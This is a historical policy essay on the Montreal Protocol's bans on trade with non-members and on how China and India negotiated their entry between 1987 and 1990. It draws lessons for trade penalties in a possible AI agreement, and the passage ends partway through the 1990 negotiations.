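# Why China and India did not treat the Montreal Protocol's trade bans as containment, and which of the reasons are missing for AI

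## The 1987 treaty and its ban on trade with non-members

In September 1987, governments concluded the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, a treaty to cut their use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then put into refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. The Protocol limited what its members could make and use, and required them to stop buying the chemicals from any state that had not joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had objected to the terms, at times sharply, but neither government treated the trade ban as a rival's attempt to hold it back.

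As of December 2026, China calls US export controls on AI chips economic coercion. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members met much less resistance, and anyone who wants to attach trade penalties to an AI agreement has a practical reason to ask why.

### The chemicals and the countries that used them

CFCs are cheap, non-toxic, non-flammable and very stable. Companies used them to cool refrigerators and air conditioners, propel sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, showed that CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer filters out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the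 Montreal Protocol* (1997), a review by an organisation of mostly rich economies, losing 1 per cent of stratospheric ozone lets in 1 to 2 per cent more of that radiation, which means more skin cancer and cataracts and poorer crops. A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released.

Rich countries did nearly all of the damage up to 1987. US industry used about a third of the world's CFCs that year, and the country had more than $128 billion worth of equipment that ran on them. The OECD review lists consumption of CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) for twenty countries and regions, in tons weighted by each chemical's power to destroy ozone. In 1986 the United States used 364,000 tons, the European Community 343,000, Japan 135,000 and Russia 129,000. China used 46,600 tons and India 2,390. The four largest users accounted for about 85 per cent of the listed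 total, China for about 4 per cent and India for 0.2 per cent. Production was even more lopsided, with developing countries making only about 5 per cent of the world's CFCs.

The early argument over controls was mostly among rich producers. Talks on an international agreement began in 1981. The United States, which had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, wanted other countries to adopt similar restrictions on particular uses. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 left this disagreement unresolved. It committed governments to share research but set no limits. Two months later British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In October 1986 DuPont, the largest US maker of CFCs, announced that substitutes could reach the market in volume within about five years if the incentives were right. Negotiators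 then settled the dispute by limiting both production and consumption, so that neither side would gain a commercial advantage from the choice of method.

China and India had marginal roles in the negotiations. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987), the official record of the closing conference, lists 55 participating states, including China. It lists India only as an observer, along with Kuwait, Poland and three others. Argentina was the only developing country on the committee that drafted the text, which had a Canadian chairman and other members from Australia, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

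The same record includes three declarations that delegates made at the end, two of which concern trade. Egypt, speaking for the developing countries, asked for an assurance that the article on cuts would not affect what the conference had agreed on trade with non-members and on special treatment for them. The Soviet Union accepted that trade in CFCs needed controls but wanted a clause letting members honour existing contracts. This was the only recorded request to loosen the trade rules, and it came from a superpower. The developing countries that were present wanted to keep the agreed terms, though Egypt could hardly speak for an observer such as India.

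The original text, which Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons. Rich members had to hold their consumption of the CFCs, defined as production plus imports minus exports, at the 1986 level from the middle of 1989. They then had to cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Neither China nor India appears in the list of signatures that follows the text.

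### Article 4 as governments wrote it in 1987

Article 4 sets the rules for trade with "non-parties", meaning states that have not joined. Paragraph 1 gave members one year from the treaty's entry into force to ban imports of controlled chemicals from non-parties. The Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, so the ban was due by 1 January 1990. UNEP's *Article 4*, the current version of the article, gives that date.

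The treaty treated exports less evenly. Under paragraph 2, developing-country members could sell no controlled chemicals to non-parties from 1 January 1993. Rich members could still sell to them, but under Article 3(c) they could no longer subtract those sales when calculating their own consumption from that date. If a rich member made 100 tons and sold 20 of them to a non-party, its consumption would count as 80 tons through 1992 but 100 tons from 1993, so the exported tons would use up part of its allowance for customers at home. This deterred rich members from selling to non-parties but did not forbid it, and India would object to the difference in treatment.

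The next two paragraphs dealt with manufactured goods rather than the chemicals themselves. Paragraph 3 gave members three years, until the start of 1992, to list products containing controlled chemicals. Each member that did not object to the list then had a year after it took effect to ban imports of those products from non-members. The list took effect in May 1992 and named vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation panels, and pre-polymers (an ingredient of foams).

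Paragraph 4 potentially had the widest reach. It concerned products made with CFCs but containing none when sold, such as flash-frozen food and circuit boards washed in a CFC solvent. Members promised only to decide within five years whether a ban was feasible. A technical panel concluded in 1993 that detecting any remaining traces of the chemicals would cost far more than it was worth to the ozone layer. Members dropped the idea at a meeting in Bangkok that year, but until then an electronics exporter could not have known that they would.

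The treaty's language is weaker on technology. Under paragraph 5, members "shall discourage" exports to non-members of technology for producing and using the controlled chemicals. Paragraph 6 commits members not to provide new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-member produce the chemicals. Neither paragraph forbids private sales, so a company willing to bear the risk itself could still build a CFC plant in a non-member state unless its own government stopped it. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recovering, recycling or destroying the chemicals, and anything that helps to develop substitutes, from both rules, so non-members kept their access to the cleaner technology.

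Paragraph 8 of Article 4 contains an exemption. It lets members accept imports from a non-member if a meeting of the members finds that state "in full compliance" with Article 2, which contains the cuts, and with Article 4 itself, and if the state has submitted its data. A government could therefore keep its export markets without joining, as long as it followed the same rules as members.

The exemption offered much less to a developing country than to a rich one. It covered the three import bans but not the 1993 export rule, so a non-member that depended on buying CFCs from developing-country members gained nothing from it. It also required compliance with Article 2, the rich countries' schedule. The ten-year delay for developing countries is in Article 5, which applies only to members. Read literally, the treaty required a poor state outside it to start cutting in 1989 to qualify, though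 the same state could have waited until 1999 as a member. The members would decide whether a state qualified, at a meeting it could attend only as an observer.

Joining was far simpler. Under Article 16, any state became a member ninety days after it deposited its instrument of ratification or accession, and existing members had no vote or veto. Late joiners immediately had to take on the obligations then in force for the founders, subject to the developing-country delay. No state could join with reservations, so one that objected to a clause had to accept it, stay out, or get the members to change the text.

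### What the ban was for

The Protocol contains no explanation of Article 4. The OECD review, written ten years later by an organisation whose members had been the main producers, identifies two purposes for the ban, securing wide membership and preventing industry from relocating. It links both to a concern about fair competition.

The competition argument for the ban is that a firm in a member state has to switch to substitutes, which in 1987 everyone expected to be more expensive and in some uses worse, while its competitor in a non-member state does not. Without a ban, the competitor can undersell the firm in its home market, and the member's government has in effect taxed its own industry to benefit a foreign one. The firm may then move its plant abroad and ship the product back, in which case the ozone layer is no better protected and the member has also lost the factory. An import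 ban removes the incentive to move. The OECD review found very few documented cases of relocation, but the ban can explain only part of this, because membership soon became nearly universal and there was hardly anywhere left to relocate to.

The ban on trade with non-members encouraged wide membership by making it expensive to stay outside the treaty. Wide membership mattered because India and China, with close to 40 per cent of the world's people, still used only small amounts of CFCs, but tens of millions of their households would soon be able to afford a refrigerator. If CFC use in Asia grew as it had in America, it would eventually cancel out the cuts in rich countries.

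A government that wants only to protect its own industry can be content once foreign goods have lost their unfair advantage, but one that wants every state to join has to hurt outsiders enough to change their minds. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) makes this distinction for trade penalties in a climate treaty. Measures that offset an advantage have to match it product by product, while measures against states that enjoy the benefits without contributing can be blunt, since "their aim, after all, would be to coerce". Article 4 served both purposes with the same clauses, so it was easy to defend as fairness to domestic firms, but that defence does not settle whether the ban was coercive.

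### The grace period and the 0.3-kilogram ceiling

Article 5 let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled chemicals per person a year put off each step of the schedule by ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs". The freeze would apply to it from 1999, the first cut from 2003 and the halving from 2008. Before 1999, the only limit on its consumption was the 0.3 kilograms per person.

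That limit was so high that it hardly constrained India. At 0.3 kilograms a person, India's population of about 830 million in 1989 gave it a ceiling of 249,000 tons a year. OECD figures put its consumption at 2,390 tons in 1986 and 7,000 tons in 1994, so 7,000 tons is a high estimate for 1989. Even at that level, India used only about 8 grams a person and could have increased its consumption thirty-five-fold before reaching the ceiling. China, with some 1.1 billion people, had a ceiling of about 330,000 tons, seven times the 46,600 tons it used in 1986.

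Halving the 1986 consumption of the four largest users would save about 485,000 tons a year. If China and India had grown all the way to their ceilings, they would have added about 530,000 tons a year, more than those cuts would save. Nobody expected them to reach those ceilings in ten years, but the possible increase was large enough that the treaty's sponsors needed both countries to join, and offering them a delay without further inducements was a gamble.

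The terms that applied to developing countries after the ten years look much less generous. A country's cuts would then start from its average use in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms a person, whichever was lower. For India, the lower figure was its own use. If that had averaged 7,000 tons, India would have had to cut to 3,500 by 2008, or about 4 grams a person at its 1989 population. The United States, with roughly 240 million people, used about 1.5 kilograms a person in 1986 and would still have been allowed about 750 grams after its 50 per cent cut. The rule also gave developing countries an awkward incentive to use more CFCs in the mid-1990s, because that would raise the level from which their cuts began.

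Developing-country members were to get part of their supply from abroad during the delay. Rich countries could exceed their production limits to meet these members' basic needs, by up to 10 per cent of their 1986 output at first and 15 per cent after 1998. According to the OECD review, this was meant to assure supplies without encouraging new CFC plants in developing countries. The provision made environmental sense because a new plant would have had a short life, but the Indian and Chinese governments could also have seen it as reserving a market for the established chemical companies.

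The 1987 text offers little help with the cost of switching. Members undertook to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid and credits, but the text specifies no amount, fund or payer. The Multilateral Fund, which would pay developing countries' agreed extra costs, came only with the 1990 amendments.

### Why a state would join

The most influential account of how such a ban works comes from Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University who studies treaties using game theory. He starts from the problem of free riding. Every country benefits from an intact ozone layer whether or not it helps to protect it, so each would prefer that the others bear the cost. Because no world government exists to enforce a contract between states, a treaty has to give each government a reason to join and stay in.

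A trade ban changes the sums. A state will join when what it loses by exclusion, plus whatever it receives for joining, comes to more than its net cost of compliance:

*E(n) + P > C*

Here *C* is the cost of giving up the chemicals minus any benefit the state gets from its own contribution to protecting the ozone layer. *P* is the payment, and *E(n)* is the cost of exclusion when *n* states have already joined. The argument depends on this cost rising with *n*. An outsider loses only two small customers when two small countries belong to the treaty, but it loses most of the world market when nearly everyone does.

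In an invented example of this effect, ten identical states each have a net compliance cost of 9, and an outsider loses 2 for every state that has joined. The table shows what an eleventh state with the same costs would do.

| Members already in | Cost of exclusion | Joins with no payment? | Joins with a payment of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | No | No |
| 3 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 8 | No | Yes |
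| 5 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 18 | Yes | Yes |

*Illustrative figures only.*

Without a payment, the tipping point is five members. With four members, exclusion costs a country 8 and compliance costs it 9, so no one else joins. With five, exclusion costs more than compliance, and each new member raises the cost of exclusion further, until every country has joined. A payment of 4 lowers the tipping point to three members. The OECD review calls the same mechanism an "accelerator factor", in which growing membership shrinks the market left to outsiders.

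The model has two stable outcomes, a treaty that few join and a treaty that everyone joins, and governments need a way to get from the first to the second. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that a credible threat of sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty also has a minimum participation clause, which keeps it from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. No government then risks sharing the cost with only a handful of others. The Montreal Protocol's clause required eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, a threshold that could not be met without the largest users.

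Real states are not identical, and their differences matter for China and India. Exclusion hurts a country in proportion to its trade with members. South Korea is the clearest case of a country with much to lose. It could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, but in 1989 it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion, largely to countries that might soon have refused goods made with CFCs. It joined in 1992. The same ban would have done much less harm to a country with a large home market, its own CFC plants and few exports of refrigerators. Leaving such a country outside would also have harmed the members more, which improved its position in any bargain over *P*.

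A threat works only if its target believes it. A trade ban also hurts the country that imposes it, because its own consumers and exporters lose trade, and Barrett argues that harsher penalties are generally harder to believe for that reason. The ozone ban was an exception because of leakage, which occurs when outsiders expand production as members cut back. Members would then lose both the industry and the environmental gain. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* argues that leakage made the ban believable, because members were better off enforcing it than tolerating the trade. Outsiders therefore had good reason to expect enforcement.

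In his 2008 article Barrett goes further and writes that Montreal's trade restrictions "have not been imposed", because the threat was enough. That needs qualifying, because the ban on importing the chemicals fell due in January 1990, when China and India were both still outside the treaty. China stayed outside for one more year and India for two. Neither country ever faced the ban on products as a non-party, since members had until May 1993 to put it in place. That ban was the one a refrigerator manufacturer had to worry about, and in that narrower sense the threat worked before anyone had to carry it out.

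India is often used to illustrate the argument. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India was planning to expand its CFC industry, but its potential export market shrank as other countries joined, and it joined too once it was promised payments. This account is plausible, but one country's accession cannot show how much the shrinking market and the payments each contributed. The OECD review calls it impossible, across the whole membership, to separate the effect of the trade ban from that of the money, the technical help, the grace period and the clear signals from chemical companies that CFCs had no future. The idea still has its appeal. Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett* page shows that in January 2024 Barrett and several co-authors were still presenting the Protocol as the model for narrow, binding climate agreements.

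### Unfair, coercive, or containment

The inequality predicts when a government will sign, but not whether it will welcome the treaty. In the invented example, if the eleventh state receives a payment of 9, equal to its full compliance cost, it joins as soon as exclusion would cause it any loss, and it is no worse off than if the treaty had never existed. If it receives no payment and nine members would shut it out, it still joins, but it is 9 units poorer and would have preferred no treaty. An observer who sees only the signature cannot tell these cases apart. Governments that object to a trade measure may be making any of three complaints, and each calls for a different answer.

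Governments may object that the rule divides burdens and rights unfairly, even if they share its purpose. The 1987 Protocol gave them several grounds for this complaint. Its export ban bound poor members and spared rich ones, an exemption withheld the grace period from non-members, and the final allowance per person was well over a hundred times larger for the United States than for India. Better terms answer this complaint, and a government can also join the treaty and keep making it.

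Non-members may call such a rule coercive, meaning that it changes their choice by making refusal costly. Article 4 was coercive by that definition, and Barrett, who admires it, says that coercion is the point of such measures. But he considers sanctions acceptable only against free riders. Some states that decline to take part damage the environment but have little interest of their own in protecting it, and he thinks it would be unfair to force them to pay for a benefit they do not want. In his view, the payments to developing countries helped make the Montreal Protocol's threat fair. Such payments leave the penalty in place but remove most of the reason to resent it. Barrett also points out that someone then has to get the rich countries to pay.

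Or they may say that the rule is containment, a policy meant to limit a rival's power whatever the rival agrees to do. Better terms and compensation do not answer this complaint, because the people making it do not believe the terms are the real issue. A measure is containment if the target can do nothing to get it lifted. By that test, Article 4 is clearly not containment on paper. It names no country, and it would have applied to a rich non-member as much as to a poor one. A state could end its exclusion by depositing a document, and no rival could block it. Even a state that refused to join had the exemption in paragraph 8, though it suited developing countries badly.

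A country could escape the ban by joining, but the terms of membership could still hold it back by closing off an industry in which it was about to catch up. Rajan (1994), in *India and the North-South Politics of Global Environmental Issues*, describes how, from the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm onward, developing countries suspected that the rich world's environmental advocacy was meant to obstruct their economic growth. The 1987 text gave some support to this suspicion, mainly because it allowed established companies extra production so that poor members would have less reason to build their own plants. The size of the 0.3-kilogram ceiling, the ten-year delay, and the fact that rich countries were cutting their own use of the same chemicals first all counted against it.

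Governments also act differently depending on their complaint. A government that thinks a rule is unfair proposes amendments. One that objects to coercion challenges the penalty and asks for its removal or for compensation. One that believes it is being contained has little reason to bargain over wording and more reason to build up its own supply, look for partners outside the treaty, or retaliate.

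## 1987 to mid-1989: why China and India stayed out

India took no part in writing the Montreal Protocol. It skipped the Vienna conference of 1985 and the preparatory meetings that followed, and the observer it sent to Montreal had no power to negotiate. Rajan, who interviewed Indian officials for his thesis, explains that India made less than half a per cent of the world's CFCs and saw ozone as a matter for the big producers. The restrictions on trade with non-members therefore surprised the government. In December 1987 a leading national newspaper attacked its "inaction at Montreal". The government replied that it was studying the issue, and took more than a year to settle on a policy.

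### India's scientists and its CFC industry

Indian scientists gave the government little reason to hurry. After an Antarctic expedition in 1988, the National Physical Laboratory concluded that "many missing links" remained and asked for more data. A. P. Mitra, the government's chief scientific adviser on ozone, told a conference in February 1989 that India produced only 0.003 kilograms of CFCs per person, a hundredth of the treaty's ceiling. He said Indian controls would therefore have "only moral and promotional value". He also knew of no evidence that skin melanoma varied much across India, although some regions get far more ultraviolet radiation than others.

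K. Chaterjee, a former consultant to the environment ministry, told Rajan that the lack of data was a convenient excuse. According to Chaterjee, several scientists were worried, but their seniors did not want to cause a public scare or take responsibility for diverting scarce money. Rajan calls this view debatable, though it is consistent with his description of scientists as usually giving the government politically safe advice.

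When the government consulted industry, it found that India had more at stake than its small output suggested. Indian plants made about 7,000 tons of CFCs in 1989 but had capacity for 15,000, and in 1988 the government had allowed further expansion. Around 80 per cent of the output went into refrigeration and air conditioning, including cold storage for food and vaccines. Indian firms had begun to sell refrigerators to the Soviet Union and the Middle East. India was apparently the only one of the developing world's four main CFC users with a surplus to export (the others were China, Brazil and South Korea), and South Korea had already shown interest in buying it.

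Article 4 threatened these plans whether or not India joined. India would lose its customers in member states if it stayed out, and its CFC customers everywhere else if it joined. Which loss was larger depended on how many of the countries it sold to joined.

In May 1989 the members made joining less attractive to a country that hoped to export. The Protocol gave developing countries the ten-year delay so that they could meet their "basic domestic needs". UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1989), the record of the members' first meeting, shows that they interpreted this phrase as ruling out expanded production of goods containing CFCs to supply other countries. India could use the delay to supply Indian homes with refrigerators, but not to build an export trade in them.

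### Clauses that put developing members at a disadvantage

India and China would also have had fewer rights as members than rich countries did. The text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published contains three clauses that India later tried to change.

| Subject | Developing-country members | Rich members |
|---|---|---|
| CFC exports to non-members, Articles 4(2) and 3(c) | No exports from 1993 | Could export, but from 1993 the exports counted towards their own consumption |
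| Votes on further cuts, Article 2(9)(c) | Too little consumption to pass or block a cut by weight | Enough consumption to block any cut |
| Withdrawal, Article 19 | Notice only after four years under the cuts | Notice under the general rule of the Vienna Convention |

Rich countries defended the difference in export rules by arguing that they had already promised to cut their output, whereas a developing country might increase its output to supply non-members. That was a reasonable worry about India, which had spare capacity and a possible customer, but it does not explain why a rich member should be allowed to keep selling to that customer.

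Under the Protocol's voting rule, if members could not agree by consensus, a further cut needed a two-thirds majority of those voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. The rule did not mention rich or poor countries, but the United States and the European Community could together block any proposal because they used more than 60 per cent of the listed CFCs and halons, on the OECD's figures for 1986. At most seven of the 31 member countries at the May 1989 meeting were developing countries, too few to block a vote. The rich members and the Soviet bloc could therefore have imposed faster cuts on every member without any developing country's support. The balance would have shifted as more developing countries joined and rich countries used less, but neither India nor China could count on that in 1989.

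The treaty let a developing country give notice of withdrawal four years after it took on the cuts, although Rajan writes that only developed members could leave. A country that used the full ten-year delay would take on its first cuts in 1999, so it could give notice in 2003 at the earliest and leave a year later. According to Rajan, the drafters apparently wanted to stop countries from benefiting from the delay and then leaving before they had cut anything. He points out that developing countries could take offence, because the clause implied that they would act in bad faith and that the delay was a gift.

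According to Rajan, developing countries could be expected to resent these clauses, but most of the evidence that India did resent them dates from after mid-1989. India first proposed changing them at a meeting in Nairobi that began in late August 1989. Malaysia's negotiator at Montreal later complained that developing countries "had been had" because they had not understood the treaty's full social and economic effects. If that is true, Egypt's closing declaration defended terms that some of the countries it spoke for did not yet fully understand.

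### "Polluter pays" in London

In March 1989 delegates from 123 countries met in London, where Britain and UNEP hoped to recruit new members to the Montreal Protocol. Just before the conference the European Community agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and the United States then announced the same aim. India and China were under pressure to join a treaty that its main sponsors already wanted to make stricter.

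Z. A. Ansari, India's environment minister, rejected the Protocol in its existing form. The Indian delegation argued that rich countries had caused the damage through decades of lavish use and so were responsible for repairing it. It said these countries also had a moral duty to pass on the substitutes their chemical companies were developing, and that it was unjust to place similar limits on all countries when their consumption was so unequal. Ansari called the treaty's promises of technical help "delightfully vague". He refused to accept that developing countries should have to buy substitutes from Western companies on purely commercial terms, and asked for a global fund to pay for the technology. He argued that this would not be charity, citing "the excellent principle of 'polluter pays' adopted in the developed world".

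On Ansari's reasoning, that principle meant rich countries would owe India the money as compensation for the damage they had done. It would not be aid, where the donor chooses the amount and the conditions.

The Indian delegation complained that developing countries faced limits similar to those on developed countries. The complaint left out the ten-year delay for developing countries, but it was fair to object that India would afterwards be allowed far less per person.

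China made much the same case in London but went further by asking rich countries to transfer the technology free of charge. According to a press report reprinted by Sikh Heritage Education (1989), both countries challenged the industrialised world to set up a fund and indicated that they would find it difficult to sign until it did. They won some sympathy. Sridath Ramphal, the Commonwealth Secretary-General, said that many developing countries had stayed out because they had "more immediate preoccupations: hunger, acute poverty, debt".

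Other governments were less reluctant. In May a British minister told Parliament that 20 countries had said at the conference that they would join and 14 more had promised to consider it seriously (Hansard, 1989). Each new member would leave India and China with fewer countries outside the treaty to trade with.

Ansari never ruled out joining. Soon after the conference he said the practical question was how to stop the damage, whoever had caused it, because "when Doomsday comes, we are not going to be spared".

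### China's condition for signing

China had followed the issue more closely than India. Zhao and Ortolano (2003), in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, trace its interest to research on ozone depletion that Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began in 1984. The research prompted Song Jian, head of the State Science and Technology Commission, to send observers to a UNEP working group in Rome in May 1986. China then took part in the Montreal conference, though UNEP recorded no declaration from the Chinese delegation.

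In 1987 the State Council, China's cabinet, told the national environmental agency to coordinate a study of the costs and benefits of signing. The ministries that worked on it were preoccupied with trade because of Article 4, which contained the protocol's trade bans. In the late 1980s China could not make enough CFCs to meet its own demand, and as late as 1991 it imported 40 per cent of what it used. Outside the protocol, it therefore stood to lose suppliers of CFCs, rather than customers as India did. Both countries would also be unable to sell members refrigerators that contained CFCs.

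The ministries disagreed about the merits of joining but agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid to developing countries. Much of this account comes from interviews that Zhao held with officials in 1997, when they already knew the outcome, but it is consistent with China's public conduct in 1989. At the members' first meeting, in Helsinki that May, China's delegates submitted a proposal entitled "Establish an international fund for protecting the ozone layer".

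China and India both attended that meeting as observers. Developing countries proposed a mechanism to transfer, free of charge, the technology for making substitutes, and some other delegations supported them. Members also put China on the list of developing countries, so that it could claim the ten-year delay if it joined. They were more guarded about money. UNEP's *Decision I/13* recognised an "urgent need" for ways to finance developing countries' obligations and asked a working group to consider options that did "not exclude the possibility of an international Fund".

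India again sent no delegation, leaving the meeting to K. P. Fabian, its ambassador in Finland. He had learned from talks with rich countries and their companies that they meant to help developing countries use substitutes, not make them. A European industry group had taken the same position in writing in April, describing the transfer of manufacturing technology as a matter for each company's normal business practice. Most rich governments also opposed a new fund, preferring to give aid directly to countries of their choice. Fabian warned that without money and technology India would become more dependent on the North, and that other countries would ignore its concerns unless it made concrete proposals.

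His advice seems to have decided the matter. The environment ministry met CFC producers and users in June and estimated that India would need $2 billion to join. Of this, $1.2 billion would pay for redesigning plants and producing substitutes, and $800 million would keep the plants running for ten years. The government now knew roughly what to ask for and set out to change the treaty.

### What kind of objections these were

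Almost all of the two governments' known public statements about the Protocol in these years were complaints that it was unfair. They objected that the countries that had caused the damage were not paying for it, that the promises of help were too vague, and that poor countries would have to buy substitutes from the companies that had profited from CFCs. The Protocol's members could fix each of these problems by changing its text, and both governments said what changes they wanted.

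The evidence of coercion lies mainly in what Indian officials expected. Rajan finds that they thought rich countries would keep increasing the pressure until India joined, because those countries could use Article 4 to restrict its trade. His clearest evidence is from July 1990, when Maneka Gandhi, who became environment minister after Ansari, said that India could not have stayed out for long and that "some years later we could have been forced to sign it without any concessions". She was defending a deal she had just negotiated, so she had a reason to stress the danger of waiting. But the expectation was realistic. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) on the Nairobi meeting shows that UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, proposed ending exports to non-members two years early, "as an incentive for non-parties to accede".

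Rich countries also felt pressured. The US negotiator Richard Benedick recalled that they saw India's demand for compulsory technology transfer as "environmental blackmail", according to an opinion article in The Hindu.

The nearest thing to a charge of containment is Rajan's own reading of the Indian statements in London. He writes that they suggested policymakers felt the Protocol was another Northern effort to dominate the South, by making it more dependent and protecting Northern companies' profits. He supports this with an interview with an environment ministry official in September 1990, eighteen months after the conference. The suspicion about profits had some basis, since US regulators expected production limits to raise prices and bring CFC makers "sizeable windfalls". But India asked the same countries for technology and the money to pay for it, which a government that felt contained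 would have had little reason to do.

Western companies traded similar accusations. In 1987 European firms alleged that the United States wanted to ban CFCs to open markets for American substitutes, in which DuPont had a head start. Tolba later said the difficulties at Montreal had been about "who was going to gain an edge over who". The commercial rivalry that shaped the treaty was mainly between the United States and Europe, so India and China had less reason to see themselves as its targets.

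No known Chinese or Indian statement from this period called the trade ban a security measure. Rajan quotes none in his account of the ozone talks, which draws on confidential sources as well as the press, and Zhao and Ortolano mention none in explaining why China held back. The UNEP records are weaker evidence, because they often attribute remarks only to "one delegation". India could have made such a charge, since it used CFCs in defence, atomic energy and space research. Rajan lists these among the essential uses that the government had to consider when it assessed the treaty's effect on supplies and prices, but he does not report that anyone cited them in a complaint about national security.

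India was probably not preparing for isolation when it decided to expand CFC production in 1988. Rajan attributes the growth in output to rising demand at home and the chance to export, and an exporter needs open markets.

Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, writes that India saw possible dependence on foreign chemicals as "green imperialism", meaning the forced imposition of environmental views for economic or political gain. The quotation he gives for the phrase is from a 1993 text by Shiva, presumably the Indian activist Vandana Shiva, which dates from after India had joined the Protocol. Shiva accuses developed countries of creating a "moral basis for green imperialism" by shifting blame from manufacturers such as DuPont to millions of poor users in India. Pfluger attributes this view to a vocal minority of the public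 and adds that the government shared the concern, but he quotes no official using the term. He also reports that this minority objected to taking money from developed countries for the phase-out, although the Chinese and Indian governments were both asking for a fund to provide it.

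## Mid-1989 to June 1990: how the terms were rewritten

The Montreal Protocol's members began to renegotiate it in August 1989. India and China had not yet joined, but both took part in the talks. Working groups met in Nairobi and Geneva over the next ten months, and in London on 29 June 1990 the members adopted faster cuts and a set of changes to the text known as the London Amendment. The changes gave India and China much of what they had asked for, but also widened the ban on trade with non-members.

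### A non-member's amendments

The first Nairobi meeting dealt with money. Mahesh Prasad, India's environment secretary, asked rich countries to transfer the substitute technology in full and to pay developing countries' "incremental costs", the extra money they would spend because of the switch. According to Rajan, he wanted an enforceable promise in the Protocol itself, with the money coming on top of existing aid. The rich countries replied that they could not design a fund until they knew the costs. *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (Gallagher 1992) reports that many developing countries suspected them of stalling. India still accepted Britain's offer to help study India's costs.

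A second meeting opened in Nairobi on 28 August to discuss the text. India brought a list of amendments, and some developed countries objected that a state outside the treaty should find a member to sponsor its proposals. The Indian delegates saw this as an attempt to silence them and threatened to walk out. The meeting then let India present its case, but on the understanding that only members could propose amendments in future.

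Four of India's five main proposals won support from both rich and poor countries. India wanted members to abolish the rich countries' veto over further cuts or give developing countries a matching one. It wanted the ban on exporting CFCs to non-members to apply to every member or to none. It also asked for equal rights of withdrawal and for specific arrangements on money and technology. None of the five proposals would have removed the bans on imports from non-members.

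The fifth proposal would have freed developing countries from all limits on their CFC use, with a review by 1999. India argued that most of them would not reach the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms a person within a decade anyway. No other country supported the proposal. Other developing countries told the Indian delegation that it was hard to defend given the scientific evidence, but they agreed to reject any faster schedule for themselves unless they received technology and money.

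At the next round, in Geneva in November 1989, India needed a sponsor, so it asked Mexico, a member, to bring the developing countries together and put forward the amendments on their behalf. Mexico did so. Egypt, Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, all members, worked alongside the non-members India, China and Brazil. The meeting broadly agreed to change the voting rule and to extend the export ban to rich members, so the procedural objection had hindered India very little.

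Non-members also joined the smaller meetings where governments prepared the compromises. UNEP's *Report of the First Session of the Third Meeting*, the record of a working group in March 1990, mentions private consultations among twenty countries, three of them non-members. India attended another round of private consultations in London on 18 and 19 June.

The members had good reason to be accommodating. By late May 1990 only 26 of about 130 developing countries had joined. A contract in Iraq also showed what India could do outside the treaty. In March European delegates asked their Indian counterparts about press reports that an Indian firm would build a CFC plant there. The Indians answered that this only showed how urgent an agreement was, and the Europeans apparently took the reply as a show of strength. The Indian delegates had not known about the contract, which other ministries had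 approved. Their leader, Madhava Sarma, urged his government to review it.

### What the switch would cost

In June 1989, India's environment ministry had estimated the country's costs at $2 billion. The study that Britain helped to pay for gave a much lower estimate. Rajan reports it as $1.2 billion for complying with a stricter Protocol, while Gallagher, citing a draft by the accountants Touche Ross, reports $1 billion for the years 1990 to 2010. Even $1 billion was a large sum for a country that used so little of the chemicals.

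Estimates for the developing world as a whole varied far more. A study for UNEP suggested at least $2 billion, and Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's director, quoted a range of $2 billion to $10 billion or more over ten to eighteen years. Rajan thinks these tentative figures helped persuade rich governments that developing countries could not or would not pay for the switch themselves.

By early March 1990 the working group had agreed on the outline of a fund. It would cover all "agreed" incremental costs, its basic rules would be part of the Protocol, contributions would come on top of aid, and the members would control it. The word "agreed" meant that the fund's governing body would have to accept each cost a developing country claimed.

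Governments still disagreed about who should pay. Developing countries wanted only rich countries to contribute, in proportion to the CFCs they had used in 1986. Most rich countries wanted every state to contribute according to the United Nations' scale for members' dues, which depends mainly on ability to pay. According to Rajan, these rich countries apparently feared that basing contributions on past CFC use would look like compensation for damage, and that developing countries would ask for the same in other environmental treaties.

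### China and India agree to consult

India's government changed at the end of 1989, but the new prime minister, V. P. Singh, kept the policy. In April 1990 his government invited 17 other developing countries to New Delhi to settle a common position before the London conference. Some guests, such as Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia, were parties to the Protocol and could vote in London, but others, including China and South Korea, were not.

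The conference asked for a fund that only rich countries would pay into but that rich and developing countries would run together. It also said developing countries would carry out the Protocol only if they had unrestricted access to substitutes and the technology for making them "on a non-commercial basis". It answered the objection that governments could not make companies hand over technology by saying that rich countries had often intervened in free markets when it suited them.

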